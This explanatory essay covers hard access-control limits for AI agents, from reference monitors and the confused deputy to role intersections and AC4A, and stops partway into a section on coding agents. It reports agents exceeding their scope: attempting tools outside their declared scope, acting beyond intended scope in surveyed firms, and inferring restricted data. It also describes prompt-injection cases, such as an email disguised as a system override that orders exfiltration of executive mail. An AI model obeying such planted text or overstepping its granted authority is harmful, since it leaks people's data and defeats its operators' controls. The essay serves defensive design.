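# Hard limits on what AI agents may do, and isolation of data between the applications that call them

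## What an agent's authority is, and what makes a limit hard

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, together with the software that runs it. An agent can use its tools to query a database, send an email, change a file or pay an invoice. Each action needs permission from the system that holds the data or the money, and those permissions together make up the agent's authority. People who run agents want limits on that authority that hold regardless of what the model has read or concluded. They also want to prevent programs that call the same agent from accessing each other's data. Most of the ideas they use come from the computer security of the 1970s and 1980s, when many users shared one machine and ran programs that nobody could fully trust.

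### How an agent acts

A language model produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names a tool and the values to pass to it. The software around the model, which engineers often call the harness, finds the request and runs the matching code. That code contacts an outside system, such as a database, and presents a credential (a password, key or token) that identifies the account behind the request. The database checks what that account may do and either carries out the request or returns an error. The harness adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next step.

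The credential therefore determines what the agent can do. An agent whose credential grants access only to the support ticket table cannot reach the salary table, whatever the model writes. If the credential grants access to everything, the agent's authority includes records that no one meant it to touch.

Suppose a company has one agent and two invoking applications, which are the programs that start the agent and on whose behalf it runs. A help-desk application passes it tickets, some from employees and some emailed from outside the company, and the agent looks up devices, updates tickets and sends replies. A payroll application, which only the payroll staff use, has it check salaries and bank details before each month's payment. Because it was easy to set up, the engineers gave the agent a single account with rights to both applications' databases.

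An agent may do something its caller is not allowed to do. For example, an employee without access to salaries asks in a ticket what a colleague earns, and the agent looks it up. An agent called by one application may also reach another application's data. These two failures often occur together, but the second can happen even when the caller is allowed to see the data. For example, a payroll clerk files a ticket about a broken spreadsheet, and the agent adds the salary figures it found to the ticket, where every help desk technician can read them.

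### Why an instruction is a weak limit

The quickest remedy is for the engineers to add a rule such as "never give salary data to the help desk" to the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives before each task. This will often work. But the model receives the rule as text in the same sequence as the ticket, the email and the attached document, and it has no dependable way to tell which parts of that sequence carry authority.

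*Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (2026) gives the example of an email headed "Q3 Audit Correction". The body reports a verified balance, then orders the agent, in text disguised as a system override, to send confidential executive emails to an outside address. In a prompt injection like this one, the model follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction. The paper claims that counter-rules, such as one never to obey instructions inside emails, "invariably collapse" under lookalike characters, invisible text and jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its rules). "Invariably" is probably too strong, and the paper is promoting its own framework. But even a rule that holds ninety-nine times out of a hundred lets one email through when an attacker sends a hundred. Models also sometimes overstep plain instructions when no attacker is involved.

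A hard limit is one that software outside the model enforces and that no text the model reads or writes can widen. One test is to suppose that the model writes the worst tool call an attacker could dictate. The limit is hard if the database would refuse that call, but it is only an instruction if it relies on the model never writing one. If an agent can edit the file that holds its permissions, the limit may look hard but is soft, because the agent can widen it by editing the file.

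### The reference monitor

The standard for an enforcement point, the place in the software where an action is allowed or refused, comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). The study was written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson was most concerned about malicious users who already have legitimate access and write programs to subvert the machine's controls. An agent that follows instructions in a hostile email is in much the same position, since it already has valid credentials.

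Anderson's proposal was the reference monitor. It checks every reference that a program makes to data, to a device or to another program against a list of what that user or program may do. One can draw the list as a matrix, with those who ask for access in the rows, the things they ask for in the columns, and the permitted kinds of access in the cells. For the company it might look like this:

| | Tickets | Salary records | Outgoing email |
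|---|---|---|---|
| Help-desk application | read, write | none | send |
| Payroll application | none | read | none |
| The agent's account | read, write | read | send |

The agent's row includes everything in the two rows above it. A database that receives only the agent's credential will grant any request that either application is allowed to make, no matter which one is calling.

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, since anyone who can alter it can switch it off. The system must always invoke it; if some programs run without it, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and testable. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody has grounds to believe it works in every case.

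He then showed how a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system, failed all three. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the program had to call the operating system's supervisor to read or write a file, and most of the supervisor ran with the register's check suspended. The supervisor couldn't serve as the monitor either, because with its supporting software it contained 200,000–300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, and several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it. An agent's harness can fail in the same way. It might check every call it passes to the payroll database, but also give the agent a command line on a machine where the database password is stored in a file. The agent could then use the password to get around even a flawless check.

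*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) audits present-day agent defences against the same criteria and concludes that only defences outside the model, such as hooks that intercept tool calls and sandboxing of the host machine, can be tamper-proof and impossible to bypass. Being outside is necessary but not sufficient, since the GCOS supervisor was also outside the user's program and still failed. The audit also finds a weakness in using a second model to judge the first one's actions. The judge is outside the agent, but its input contains the text of the action it is judging, so hostile text can still reach it.

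What a monitor outside the data would look like is easiest to see in the formal version that *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives. The monitor has a state μ. When the agent requests tool *t* with arguments *args*, a function returns a response *r*, either Allowed or Denied, and a new state μ′:

mdecide μ *t* *args* = (*r*, μ′)

Every request passes through this function, and so does every read from an untrusted source. A call can change the monitor's state in no other way. The conversation is not among the inputs. An injected email may change which call the model proposes and what arguments it fills in, but it has no other route to the decision. (A rule that interprets free text inside the arguments gives some of this protection back.)

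Showing that a working monitor meets the requirements is harder than defining one that would. *Kairos* (2026) places its monitor at the host's input/output layer, where it runs on every event in both directions. This supports the claim that the monitor is always invoked, but *Kairos* only assumes that it is tamper-proof and small. *Kairos* also concedes a problem that hardening the monitor cannot solve. Whether an action is authorised often depends on where the request came from, which a monitor can only approximate, and on what the user intended, which nobody can fully specify beforehand. A monitor that can only allow or refuse will therefore either block some legitimate work or let some attacks through.

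Anderson left identification out of the concept, which assumes that the system can identify each user at all times. That is a large assumption for a shared agent. The payroll database can identify the agent's account with certainty and still be unable to determine whether a payroll clerk or a stranger's email prompted the request.

### Least privilege

A monitor enforces its list whether or not the list is a good one. The usual starting point for deciding what the list should contain is the principle of least privilege, from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this principle, every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. The main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also makes misuse of a privilege easier to investigate, because investigators need to examine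 only the few programs that held it.

Two of their other principles apply directly to agents. The first is that access should require explicit permission and be refused by default. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, so a user soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions allows something that may go unnoticed for years. The second is that the system should check authority on every access. Designers should be wary of any shortcut that remembers the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. Saltzer and Schroeder offered these principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

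Least privilege is awkward to apply to agents because their job isn't fixed in advance. The programmers of a 1975 payroll program knew its one job when they wrote it, but a general-purpose agent gets its job from a sentence that someone types. The smallest set of privileges that covers everything the company might ask of the agent is nearly the whole matrix. A single ticket about a broken laptop requires only access to that ticket and one device record, and permission to reply. The principle is therefore useful only if the agent's privileges change with each call, and Saltzer and Schroeder singled out changes of authority during operation as a severe complication at every level of protection.

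### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) is the classic account of how excess privilege does damage. It tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. The story involves a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can run. The compiler was in a directory named SYSX, where it also kept a file of statistics on how customers used the programming language, so the operators gave it a licence to write files in SYSX. Customers could also give the compiler the name of a file for debugging output.

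The company also kept its billing records in a file in SYSX. A customer learned the file's name and told the compiler to write the debugging output there. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had its licence, and the output overwrote the billing records.

The obvious repairs do not work well. The compiler cannot refuse to write to every file in another directory, because customers have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It cannot refuse everything in SYSX, because somebody with proper access might want output there, and the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote that part of the code. It could refuse the billing file by name, but then someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when the operators added the licence.

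Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the customer and the licence, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. It was a deputy, acting for someone else while also holding powers of its own, and it mixed up the two sets of powers. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities. But some applications soon needed more than two, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files.

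Security engineers call the underlying arrangement ambient authority. A program names an object and an operation, and the system checks whether any of the program's standing permissions allow it. This arrangement is usually paired with access-control lists, in which each object has a list of the principals (people, applications or agents that can hold permissions) that may use it. The alternative is the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to the object it names. In Hardy's solution, the compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the customer would hand it another for the output file. A customer without a capability for the billing records could not give the compiler access to them just by naming the file.

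Access lists store the columns of the matrix and capabilities store its rows. The choice affects more than storage, because a capability keeps the name and the permission together, so a name from one party cannot be used with permission from another. Hardy also reports that capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems with access lists, and fast as well, though he gives no figures and was then senior architect at a firm that had its own capability system.

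The company's agent is in the same position as the compiler. A ticket mentions employee record 4471, the agent passes the number to the payroll database, and the database accepts the request because the agent is on its list. Prompt injection makes the problem worse. Hardy's customer could supply only a file name, and the compiler's code determined what was done with it. Someone who plants text in an email can supply the entire request, and does not need to be a customer. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, describes the agent as a deputy that uses privileges on the user's behalf, so manipulation that once produced wrong text now produces wrong actions. The survey notes that attackers can also poison tool documentation to steer an agent towards malicious tools.

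Capabilities help here, but less than they would have helped Tymshare. If the help-desk application gives the agent a capability for only one ticket, the number 4471 is harmless. But if the agent holds capabilities from both applications at once, the model chooses which one to use, and the email it reads can influence that choice. In a compiler, fixed code would make the choice. The agent is then protected only by withholding capabilities it doesn't need for that call, which is least privilege again.

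### The confinement problem

Even if all of this works and the agent never opens a record without proper authority, the payroll application's data may still leak, because the application has to give the agent salaries to check. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, described this problem using a customer, which is a program with data, and a service, which is another program that the customer calls but may not trust. The confinement problem is to run the service so that it can pass information only to its caller. Lampson observed that a service's output shows evidence of bad work but generally no sign of a leak.

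Lampson listed several ways a service can leak data. A service with memory can collect data during one call and return it during another. It can also write a permanent file, create a temporary one that someone else can read, send a message to another process, or encode data in the bill for its work. Two programs can pass information one bit at a time by opening and closing files that the system locks. A service can also vary its load on the machine while another program measures the changes in speed. He sorted these leaks into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which no one designed to carry information.

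Here payroll is the customer, the agent is the service, and the help desk is the other program that must learn nothing. The agent can cause Lampson's first leak by accident if it saves a summary after a payroll run and retrieves it while answering a help desk ticket. An agent that two applications share is a very large shared mechanism. Two years after Lampson's paper, Saltzer and Schroeder made the general point that every mechanism users share is a potential path for information between them, and that designers should keep such mechanisms to a minimum.

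Lampson's first rule is that a confined program must be memoryless, keeping nothing from one call to the next. This was easy to arrange for a procedure in 1973, but people often want an agent to remember. Adding a second rule, that the program call no other program, would be enough to confine it, but Lampson thought this impractical, and agents depend on tools. He replaced the second rule with a weaker one, that any program the confined program calls must be either trusted or confined as well. For the company, this rule covers every tool and server that the agent uses on payroll's behalf.

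Lampson's rule for the bill and the covert channels is that the caller must determine what goes into them, and the system must enforce this, slowing the program down if necessary. He doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and he expected that enforcement might take considerable resources. For customers who could tolerate some leakage, he suggested the less demanding option of limiting how much the covert channels can carry.

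## How roles cap what an agent may do

The access matrix for the help desk and payroll has only three rows, so an administrator could fill it in by hand. In a company with a thousand employees and dozens of agents, every new hire and every new application would mean editing hundreds of cells. Many organisations therefore group permissions into named roles that match jobs and give those roles to people, which is called role-based access control. Roles can also set an outer limit on what an agent may do, but only if the system checks the roles of everyone involved in a request. Companies often set up shared agents so that the system checks only one party's roles.

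### The formal model

Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, defined the model with four sets: users *U*, roles *R*, permissions *P* and sessions *S*. A permission approves one kind of access to one or more objects, such as reading salary records. Two relations connect the sets:

- User assignment, UA ⊆ *U* × *R*, lists which users hold which roles.
- Permission assignment, PA ⊆ *P* × *R*, lists which permissions belong to which roles.

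Users get permissions only through roles. When a clerk moves from payroll to the help desk, an administrator changes the roles assigned to her (UA) and leaves the permissions assigned to each role (PA) unchanged.

A session belongs to one user, who activates some of the roles she holds. If roles(*s*) is the set of active roles in session *s*, the permissions available are

perms(*s*) = { *p* : (*p*, *r*) ∈ PA for some *r* in roles(*s*) }

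The permissions of the active roles combine, so a payroll manager who only wants to read a ticket can leave her payroll role switched off.

Sandhu and colleagues treated users as human beings but noted that the concept could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents". Their basic model lets users choose which roles to activate. This works badly for an agent, because a hostile email could get its language model to activate the payroll role. The software that starts the session has to choose the roles instead.

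Roles can also form a hierarchy, in which a senior role inherits the permissions of the roles below it. This hierarchy is a partial order, so a role inherits from every level below it, and two different roles cannot inherit from each other. If Payroll Manager is above Payroll Clerk, and Payroll Clerk is above Employee, the manager gets the permissions of all three.

Constraints limit which roles a user may hold or activate. The best known is separation of duty, which, for example, stops one person from both requesting a payment and approving it. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) defines the static form as a pair (role set, *n*), where no user may hold *n* or more roles from the set. With the pair ({Requester, Approver}, 2), nobody can hold both roles. A looser constraint lets someone hold both but not activate them at the same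 time.

Sandhu and colleagues warned that these constraints fail if one person has two user identifiers. An agent can act as a second identifier. For example, a clerk who may only request payments can get them approved by instructing an agent that holds the Approver role. Administrators should therefore treat the agent and the person it acts for as one user when they apply the constraint.

The power to change roles is separate from the power to use them. In the 1996 model, only administrative roles can hold administrative permissions, and these roles do not overlap with ordinary ones. An agent with no administrative role cannot widen its own permissions, and without that separation a role would not be a hard limit.

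### Whose identity the agent uses

An agent can log in with the user's credentials, so the database applies her roles to it. An employee who may not see salaries then cannot see them through the agent either. But the agent can also reach everything else she can. If a payroll clerk asks it to tidy one spreadsheet, it also gets access to the salary table, the bank details and her mailbox. Michael Scott, the security chief of the data-security vendor Immuta, argues in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* that agents should be lower-trust identities that do not inherit all of a user's access, since they may find ways to do a task that nobody anticipated when granting that access. Sharing credentials also makes the logs harder to interpret, because the clerk's actions and the agent's appear under one name. A payroll check that runs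 overnight may have no user whose credentials it can use.

The company in the example chose a shared service account, a single set of credentials that the agent uses for every caller. When an employee without access to salaries files a ticket asking what a colleague earns, the harness sends the query with the agent's credentials. The payroll database finds that account on its list and returns the figure, which the agent includes in its reply. This disclosure can happen without an attacker, even though the database applies its rule correctly.

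*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses almost the same case to define a confused deputy. If *A* is the set of permitted accesses, the failure occurs when the agent opens a target for which

(user, target) ∉ *A* but (agent, target) ∈ *A*

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) explicitly states a further condition, that the agent acts because of the user's request. This condition matters because a nightly payroll run also uses rights that most employees lack, but does so legitimately.

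In a January 2026 article for The Hacker News, the security vendor Wing Security describes a similar case, presented as an example rather than a documented incident. A new hire with limited permissions asks a marketing agent to analyse why customers leave, and gets detailed data about specific customers whose records he can't open himself. The logs list the agent as the one accessing the data, so reviewers can't see that he asked for it. Giving the agent's account more access than its callers have, without checking who is calling, is a misconfiguration, although the article claims that nothing was misconfigured.

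The remaining option is to give the agent its own identity and role, as Microsoft recommended in guidance published in July 2026. Under that guidance, each agent should have a dedicated identity with a documented purpose and a named human owner, not a reused service account or a secret shared by several agents. Its roles should match small units of work, such as "Create a draft ticket", instead of teams or the organisation chart. Reading and writing should have separate roles, and deletion, export and privilege changes should need extra approval. The identity stays the same for the agent's life, while any additional permissions expire when the workflow that needed them ends.

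Microsoft also describes how these limits tend to weaken over time. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its first job seems to need nothing more. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so somebody adds write access without redesigning the role. Permissions that are harmless separately can also create risks together. An agent with access to email, files, tickets and a code repository can connect information across all four, even though nobody approved that combined access. Microsoft therefore advises companies to analyse all of an agent's permissions together. The guidance contains no measurements of how much any of this helps.

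A dedicated identity makes the logs clearer and lets an administrator shut off one agent without disabling others. It does not by itself stop the salary disclosure, because the employee still gets the answer if the agent's role includes salary records and the database checks only that role.

### Effective permissions

For an action to be legitimate, three conditions should hold. The user must be allowed to do it, or the agent becomes a confused deputy. The agent's role must include it, or the agent is doing a job that nobody gave it. The invoking application must also be allowed to do it, or one application can reach another's data. The actions that meet all three conditions are the intersection of three sets:

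*E* = *P*(user) ∩ *P*(agent) ∩ *P*(application)

*E* is the set of effective permissions. Each set on the right is the union of the permissions granted by one party's active roles, and one party's permissions do not add to another's. If an administrator gives the agent a new permission by mistake, *E* still cannot include a permission that the user or the application lacks. A shared service account in effect sets *E* = *P*(agent), where engineers have given the agent every permission that any application needs.

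In the table below, the agent keeps its broad role, and "tickets" means reading and writing them.

| Request | User may use | Agent's role allows | Application may use | Effective permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee, through the help desk | tickets, email | tickets, salaries, email | tickets, email | tickets, email |
| Payroll clerk, through the help desk | tickets, salaries, email | tickets, salaries, email | tickets, email | tickets, email |
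| Payroll clerk, through payroll | tickets, salaries, email | tickets, salaries, email | salaries | salaries |
| Employee, through payroll | tickets, email | tickets, salaries, email | salaries | none |

The employee can no longer get the colleague's salary. The formula includes the application's permissions because of cases like the clerk's ticket about a broken spreadsheet. She and the agent may both read salaries, so only the help desk's lack of access keeps salaries out of the ticket. When she uses the payroll application, the agent can read salaries but cannot email them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that permission to read a document need not include permission to transmit it, so each boundary the data crosses needs its own decision.

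The formula needs a user, and some requests don't have an obvious one. A stranger who emails the help desk has no account, so the intersection is empty and the agent cannot reply. The company needs a small role for unknown senders, perhaps limited to opening a ticket and receiving an answer. Treating the technician on duty as the user would be a mistake, because the agent would then act on the stranger's text with the technician's permissions. Overnight jobs need an equivalent, such as a role for the scheduled task with a named owner.

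The intersection also limits what an injected instruction can lead the agent to do, but it doesn't prevent the injection. If the payroll agent reads a hostile note attached to a bank form, the note can still steer the agent towards anything in *E*.

Finally, the system making the decision must receive all three identities, usually in a token that carries permissions, but a chain of agents can lose them. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarise invoices in an inbox, and one of the messages requests a payment. The agent hands that request to a finance agent without passing on the read-only restriction, and the payment tool accepts the finance agent's valid credential. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for a related failure, in which an assistant that can only look people up in a directory asks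 a specialist agent that can read full records. The test uses an inventory of the fields the requester may receive to detect disclosure of any others.

### Permission boundaries

Inheritance can widen an agent's role without anyone editing that role. For example, a help-desk agent's role might inherit from the general Employee role. If an administrator then gives Employee access to the absence calendar, the agent can also read who is on sick leave, even though the administrator was thinking only of human employees.

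A permission boundary prevents this. It is a maximum set *B* that applies regardless of inheritance:

*P*(agent) = *B* ∩ (all permissions from the agent's roles)

The boundary *B* grants no permissions of its own. If it contains only tickets, devices and email, the agent can't use the absence calendar even after the administrator adds it to Employee, nor anything else outside *B* that someone adds later. Sandhu and colleagues proposed a different protection, the private role, whose permissions no other role inherits. But a private role works only if the person adding a permission remembers to put it there, whereas the boundary protects the agent even when that person has never heard of it. The people who edit ordinary roles should not be able to edit the boundary, or one mistaken change could widen both.

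The boundary limits what the agent can ever do, and the permissions for a particular task can be much narrower. In *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) recommend giving an agent only the tools it needs for each step, so that an agent adding up a total has a calculator but cannot send email. They treat roles as a further layer that determines what class of actions the agent may ever perform.

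### Hiding a tool and refusing a call

Developers can limit an agent by leaving a tool out of the list the model receives. This makes mistakes less likely, since the model has no description of the tool. It is a hard limit only if the software also blocks any call the model still makes to that tool.

Even refusing calls by tool name leaves a gap, because an agent can still call a permitted tool with values it isn't authorised to use. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) distinguishes deciding which tools an agent has from deciding whether a call with particular values is allowed. He audited public code for two widely used agent frameworks, LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and for the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which lets agents work with payments. All three limited the available tools by default, but none by default checked the values in each call and refused the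 call if they weren't authorised.

To demonstrate the gap, he gave LangChain a fixed tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. The account number had the right format, so the standard software made the change in a simulated payment system. A checker with a list of approved accounts refused the same call. The audit concerns default settings, and a developer can add such a check to any of the three. But a company that relies on hiding payroll tools from its help-desk agent, while giving it a tool for reading employee records, still has to decide which employee's record each call may open.

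### A deployment in cloud infrastructure

*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, by Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), describes a system that combines most of these parts. It controls more than 20 agents that help run a large cloud provider's network. The system allows an action only if the user's permissions, the agent's role and the execution context all permit it. The context includes the incident that triggered the work and any time limit.

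A request must pass five layers:

1. The caller must belong to an approved security group.
2. The role must include the tool.
3. The role must include the particular function, such as reading a device's details but not changing its configuration.
4. The values in the call must satisfy any patterns set for them.
5. The context must fit, for example an active incident and no more than ten devices.

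Any layer can refuse the request, and anything that the policy does not mention is forbidden.

The teams that own the tools define roles for them in version-controlled files, and other teams combine these into roles that span several tools. For example, one role for network operators combines the reading role for a network-mapping service with one more function and viewing rights on two other tools. A pattern limits the mapping service to data centres whose names begin with dc1-, dc2- or dc3-.

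Other patterns list what to forbid, and these are more fragile. One example blocks changes to environments whose names contain "prod-", so it would not block changes to one named "production-east". A pattern listing the permitted names would exclude that environment, which is Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for refusing by default. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that text patterns cannot express every constraint that depends on meaning.

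They report that in eight months there were no unauthorised writes and the system blocked all 47 privilege-escalation attempts it detected. It wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations, and each check took 3.2 milliseconds on average. They also found that hiding tools was not enough, because the models hallucinated capabilities and agents regularly tried to use tools outside their declared scope.

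The system's builders reported these figures, which come from one deployment. A write allowed by a badly written policy would also count as authorised, so the zero partly measures whether the system followed its own rules. The agents also had few chances to do serious harm. They could not write to core platform services or network devices, though the published access matrix lets them write to some telemetry and corporate systems. They passed riskier changes to pre-approved workflows with fixed steps.

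### Are roles too coarse, too many or beside the point?

A role grants more than least privilege allows because it covers a whole job rather than a single task. The help-desk role, for example, covers every ticket even when a request involves only one. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that organisations accepted such broad permissions because nobody could change a person's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can use it, along with the role and the company's policy, to calculate a narrower set of permissions before work begins.

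This is a good reply as long as the role remains the outer limit. The task text may be a ticket written by an attacker, and a calculation that trusts it could grant the permissions the attacker asks for. For this reason, Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of the policy should come from a model's output. If the calculation can only remove permissions from a role that people defined, an attacker who manipulates it can gain at most the role's full permissions.

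Roles also do not limit the combined effect of several actions, and finer permissions do not fix this. In Ma and colleagues' running example, several service agents each give a customer credit within their own limits, and together they exceed the company's cap, although no single action breaks a role's rules. Sandhu and colleagues had already left control over sequences of operations out of their model and suggested building it on top. A monitor that keeps a running total can enforce the cap.

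The usual complaint in large organisations is that roles multiply. Sandhu and colleagues wrote in 1996 that large systems could have hundreds or thousands of roles, and Microsoft's advice to define roles around small tasks will add more. Using the intersection greatly reduces the number of permission sets a company has to maintain. A company with 20 job roles, 15 agent roles and 10 applications has 3,000 possible combinations but needs only 45 sets, because the software works out each combination when a request arrives.

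Someone still has to maintain the 45. Malik and colleagues moved that work from a central team to the teams that owned the tools. The median time for a policy change fell from 5.3 days to 0.8, and conflicts between policies fell from 8.2 a month to 1.4. These are before-and-after figures from a system that was also changing in other ways. Malik and colleagues list as a limitation that distributing the work assumes every tool team can write a sound policy.

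The objection that an agent can infer data it may not read is harder to answer. In TechRadar's *AI agents are about to make access control obsolete*, the technology chief of the vendor Token Security imagines a retailer's sales assistant that may not see personal data. When asked which customers are likely to cancel, it combines activity logs, support tickets and purchase histories to produce a list of specific people. In the company's case, a help-desk agent that can read job grades and published pay bands can estimate a salary without opening the payroll database.

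Part of the retailer's problem is an ordinary permission error. If the logs let the assistant pick out individual customers, it already had access to personal data. The pay-band example may involve no such error, since each source may be harmless alone. Administrators can make the two read permissions mutually exclusive within a session, but this works only if nothing carries over between sessions, and it removes some of the connections that make an agent useful. The article proposes governing the agent's intent instead, partly with models that detect suspicious inference. An attacker can influence the text those models evaluate, so they can supplement a role but not replace it. Preventing the agent from drawing conclusions from what it has read requires controls on the data and the answers, because roles control only what it reads.

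### How companies grant permissions in practice

Companies seem to value these limits more than they use them. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports an October 2026 survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Most considered restricting an AI system's access more important than anticipating every possible threat. But when they chose their two main controls, about a quarter named a clear definition of what an agent may do, which ranked last. Instructions and constraints built into the AI itself ranked near the top, along with outside containment and human oversight.

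The article does not name the survey's sponsor. The only person it quotes is Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, a security vendor, so the survey may be Illumio's. The ranking also shows only a limited amount, because respondents could name just two controls, and a company may define permissions without ranking that among its top two. Nandakumara's explanation is still plausible. It is hard to know what a new agent will need, and nobody wants to disrupt a workflow that has become useful, so companies plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, and "that day rarely comes".

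In a survey of 202 enterprise leaders reported in Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents least-privilege access. Only 34% checked an agent's authorisation when it attempted a specific action. An agent had acted outside its intended scope at 65% of the organisations, with 29% reporting measurable business impact and 36% a near miss. According to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026), the research firm EMA conducted the survey for Cequence, which sells protection for agents.

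Shared identities appear to be common as well. Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026) surveyed 900 technology leaders in the US and UK and found that only 17% gave each agent its own identity. On average, companies enforced a policy on what an agent could do for 51% of their agents. The exact percentages in these surveys deserve little weight, because respondents are reporting on their own companies and vendors such as Gravitee, which sells agent-management software, have an interest in alarming results.

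## How access is confined to one project or resource

A role limits the kinds of action an agent may take, but usually not which resources the agent may act on. A project scope specifies those resources. The project is a container of resources, such as a repository or a workspace, and may also hold the agent's stored conversations and files.

An agent needs limits on both what it can do and which projects it can reach. A read-only agent can still read a secret and repeat it to the wrong person, and an agent confined to one project can still delete everything there.

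### Permissions on a tree of resources

Most systems arrange their resources as a tree. The company's might look like this:

- Organisation
  - Support project
    - Ticket database
      - Ticket 1203
  - Payroll project
    - Salary database
      - Employee record 4471

An administrator grants a permission at one node, and the grant covers everything below it. Write *x* ≤ *n* if resource *x* is node *n* itself or lies below it. A grant of action *a* at node *n* then covers a request to perform action *b* on *x* if

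*a* = *b* and *x* ≤ *n*

Permission to read at the Support project covers ticket 1203 and no salary record. The same permission at the organisation node covers both.

The tree also makes it easy to intersect the permissions of user, agent and application, because any two nodes either don't overlap or one lies below the other. Suppose the employee may read the Support project, the agent may read the whole organisation, and the help desk application's permission for this run covers only ticket 1203. The agent can then read only that ticket. If the application's permission covered only the Payroll project instead, the agent could read nothing.

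A grant high in the resource tree saves work because it also covers resources added later. Like an inherited role, it can widen without anyone editing it. If a manager moves a spreadsheet of pay bands into the Support project, every agent with read access to that project can open it. Grants on single records avoid this, but writing one by hand for each of ten thousand tickets is impractical, so software has to work out which resources each call accesses.

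### AC4A: computing what each call needs

Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, describe a framework that does this. Their starting point is that an agent asked to add one event to a calendar usually gets the whole calendar interface, which may also let it read and change every other event. In AC4A, each application supplies four things:

1. One or more trees of resource types, such as year, month and day for a calendar.
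2. A list of actions, such as read, write and create.
3. A permission function, which takes the name of a call and the values in it and returns the permissions the call needs.
4. A difference function, which compares a needed resource with one the agent holds and returns the part of the need that remains.

AC4A intercepts each call, obtains the list of needed permissions and subtracts the agent's permissions one at a time. For a single action, let *N* be the needed resource and *H*₁, …, *H*ₖ the resources the agent holds for that action. Then

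*R*₀ = {*N*}

*R*ᵢ = the union of difference(*r*, *H*ᵢ) over all *r* in *R*ᵢ₋₁

AC4A allows a call only if *R*ₖ is empty for every action the call needs. If a call reads events from 1 January to 15 February and the agent may read only January, the February dates remain in *R*ₖ and AC4A refuses the call. The application's developer chooses the granularity of permissions. If the permission function rounds up to whole months, AC4A would refuse this call even to an agent with permission for exactly those 46 days.

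In the paper's calendar example, a user asks the agent to find free time in June 2026. AC4A blocks the call because the agent has no permissions yet. The user grants read access to June 2026, and the same call succeeds. A request for July then fails because the grant covers only June, and a request to add an event on 29 June fails because the grant is read-only.

AC4A attaches the permission to the month itself, so it also applies when the agent uses the calendar through a web browser, where a rule attached to one calendar tool would have no effect. A configuration file links parts of the page to resources and actions, and AC4A covers the parts the agent may not use before the agent sees the page. After the June grant, the calendar grid became visible but the save button stayed blocked.

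The weak point is the mapping from calls and page elements to resources. Page elements that the configuration file doesn't mention are visible by default, because most are headings, logos and menus. If the site's owner redesigns the page and the file's entry for the calendar grid no longer matches it, an agent without permission to read the grid can see it.

AC4A cannot check whether the permission function's output is correct. In the paper, a sample function for a calendar treats a call as a read unless its name contains a word such as "create" or "edit", so a call named delete_event would need only read permission. Sharma and Grossman say the framework's most significant practical limitation is the work of writing and maintaining these mappings.

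Sharma and Grossman evaluated AC4A with two demonstrations. In the first, it protected the history of past games in a tic-tac-toe program. In the second, an agent booked a flight using Outlook Calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. The agent could search for flights but could not book flight DL 1847 until the user gave it permission to make that booking, and it needed separate permission to read the credit card. Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests by hand. They do not report how many attacks AC4A blocks, how often it interrupts legitimate tasks or how often users make mistakes when writing permissions, so the demonstrations show only that the check works as designed in these cases.

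AC4A's permissions also last until someone removes them. If a user grants write access to a date so that the agent can move one meeting, the agent can later use it to delete another meeting on that date. When AC4A refuses a call, it can have a language model draft the missing permission. In one optional mode, AC4A then grants that permission without asking anyone, so the limit is no longer hard. Sharma and Grossman call this mode "not secure at all", apart from the log it keeps.

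### What coding agents confine

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compares the controls in 21 agent systems as of April 2026. Many of these systems write and run code. In 16 of the 21, someone can limit which tools, files, networks or environments the agent may use. The table gives examples of the limits that matter most for code and the layer that Wang and colleagues found enforcing each.

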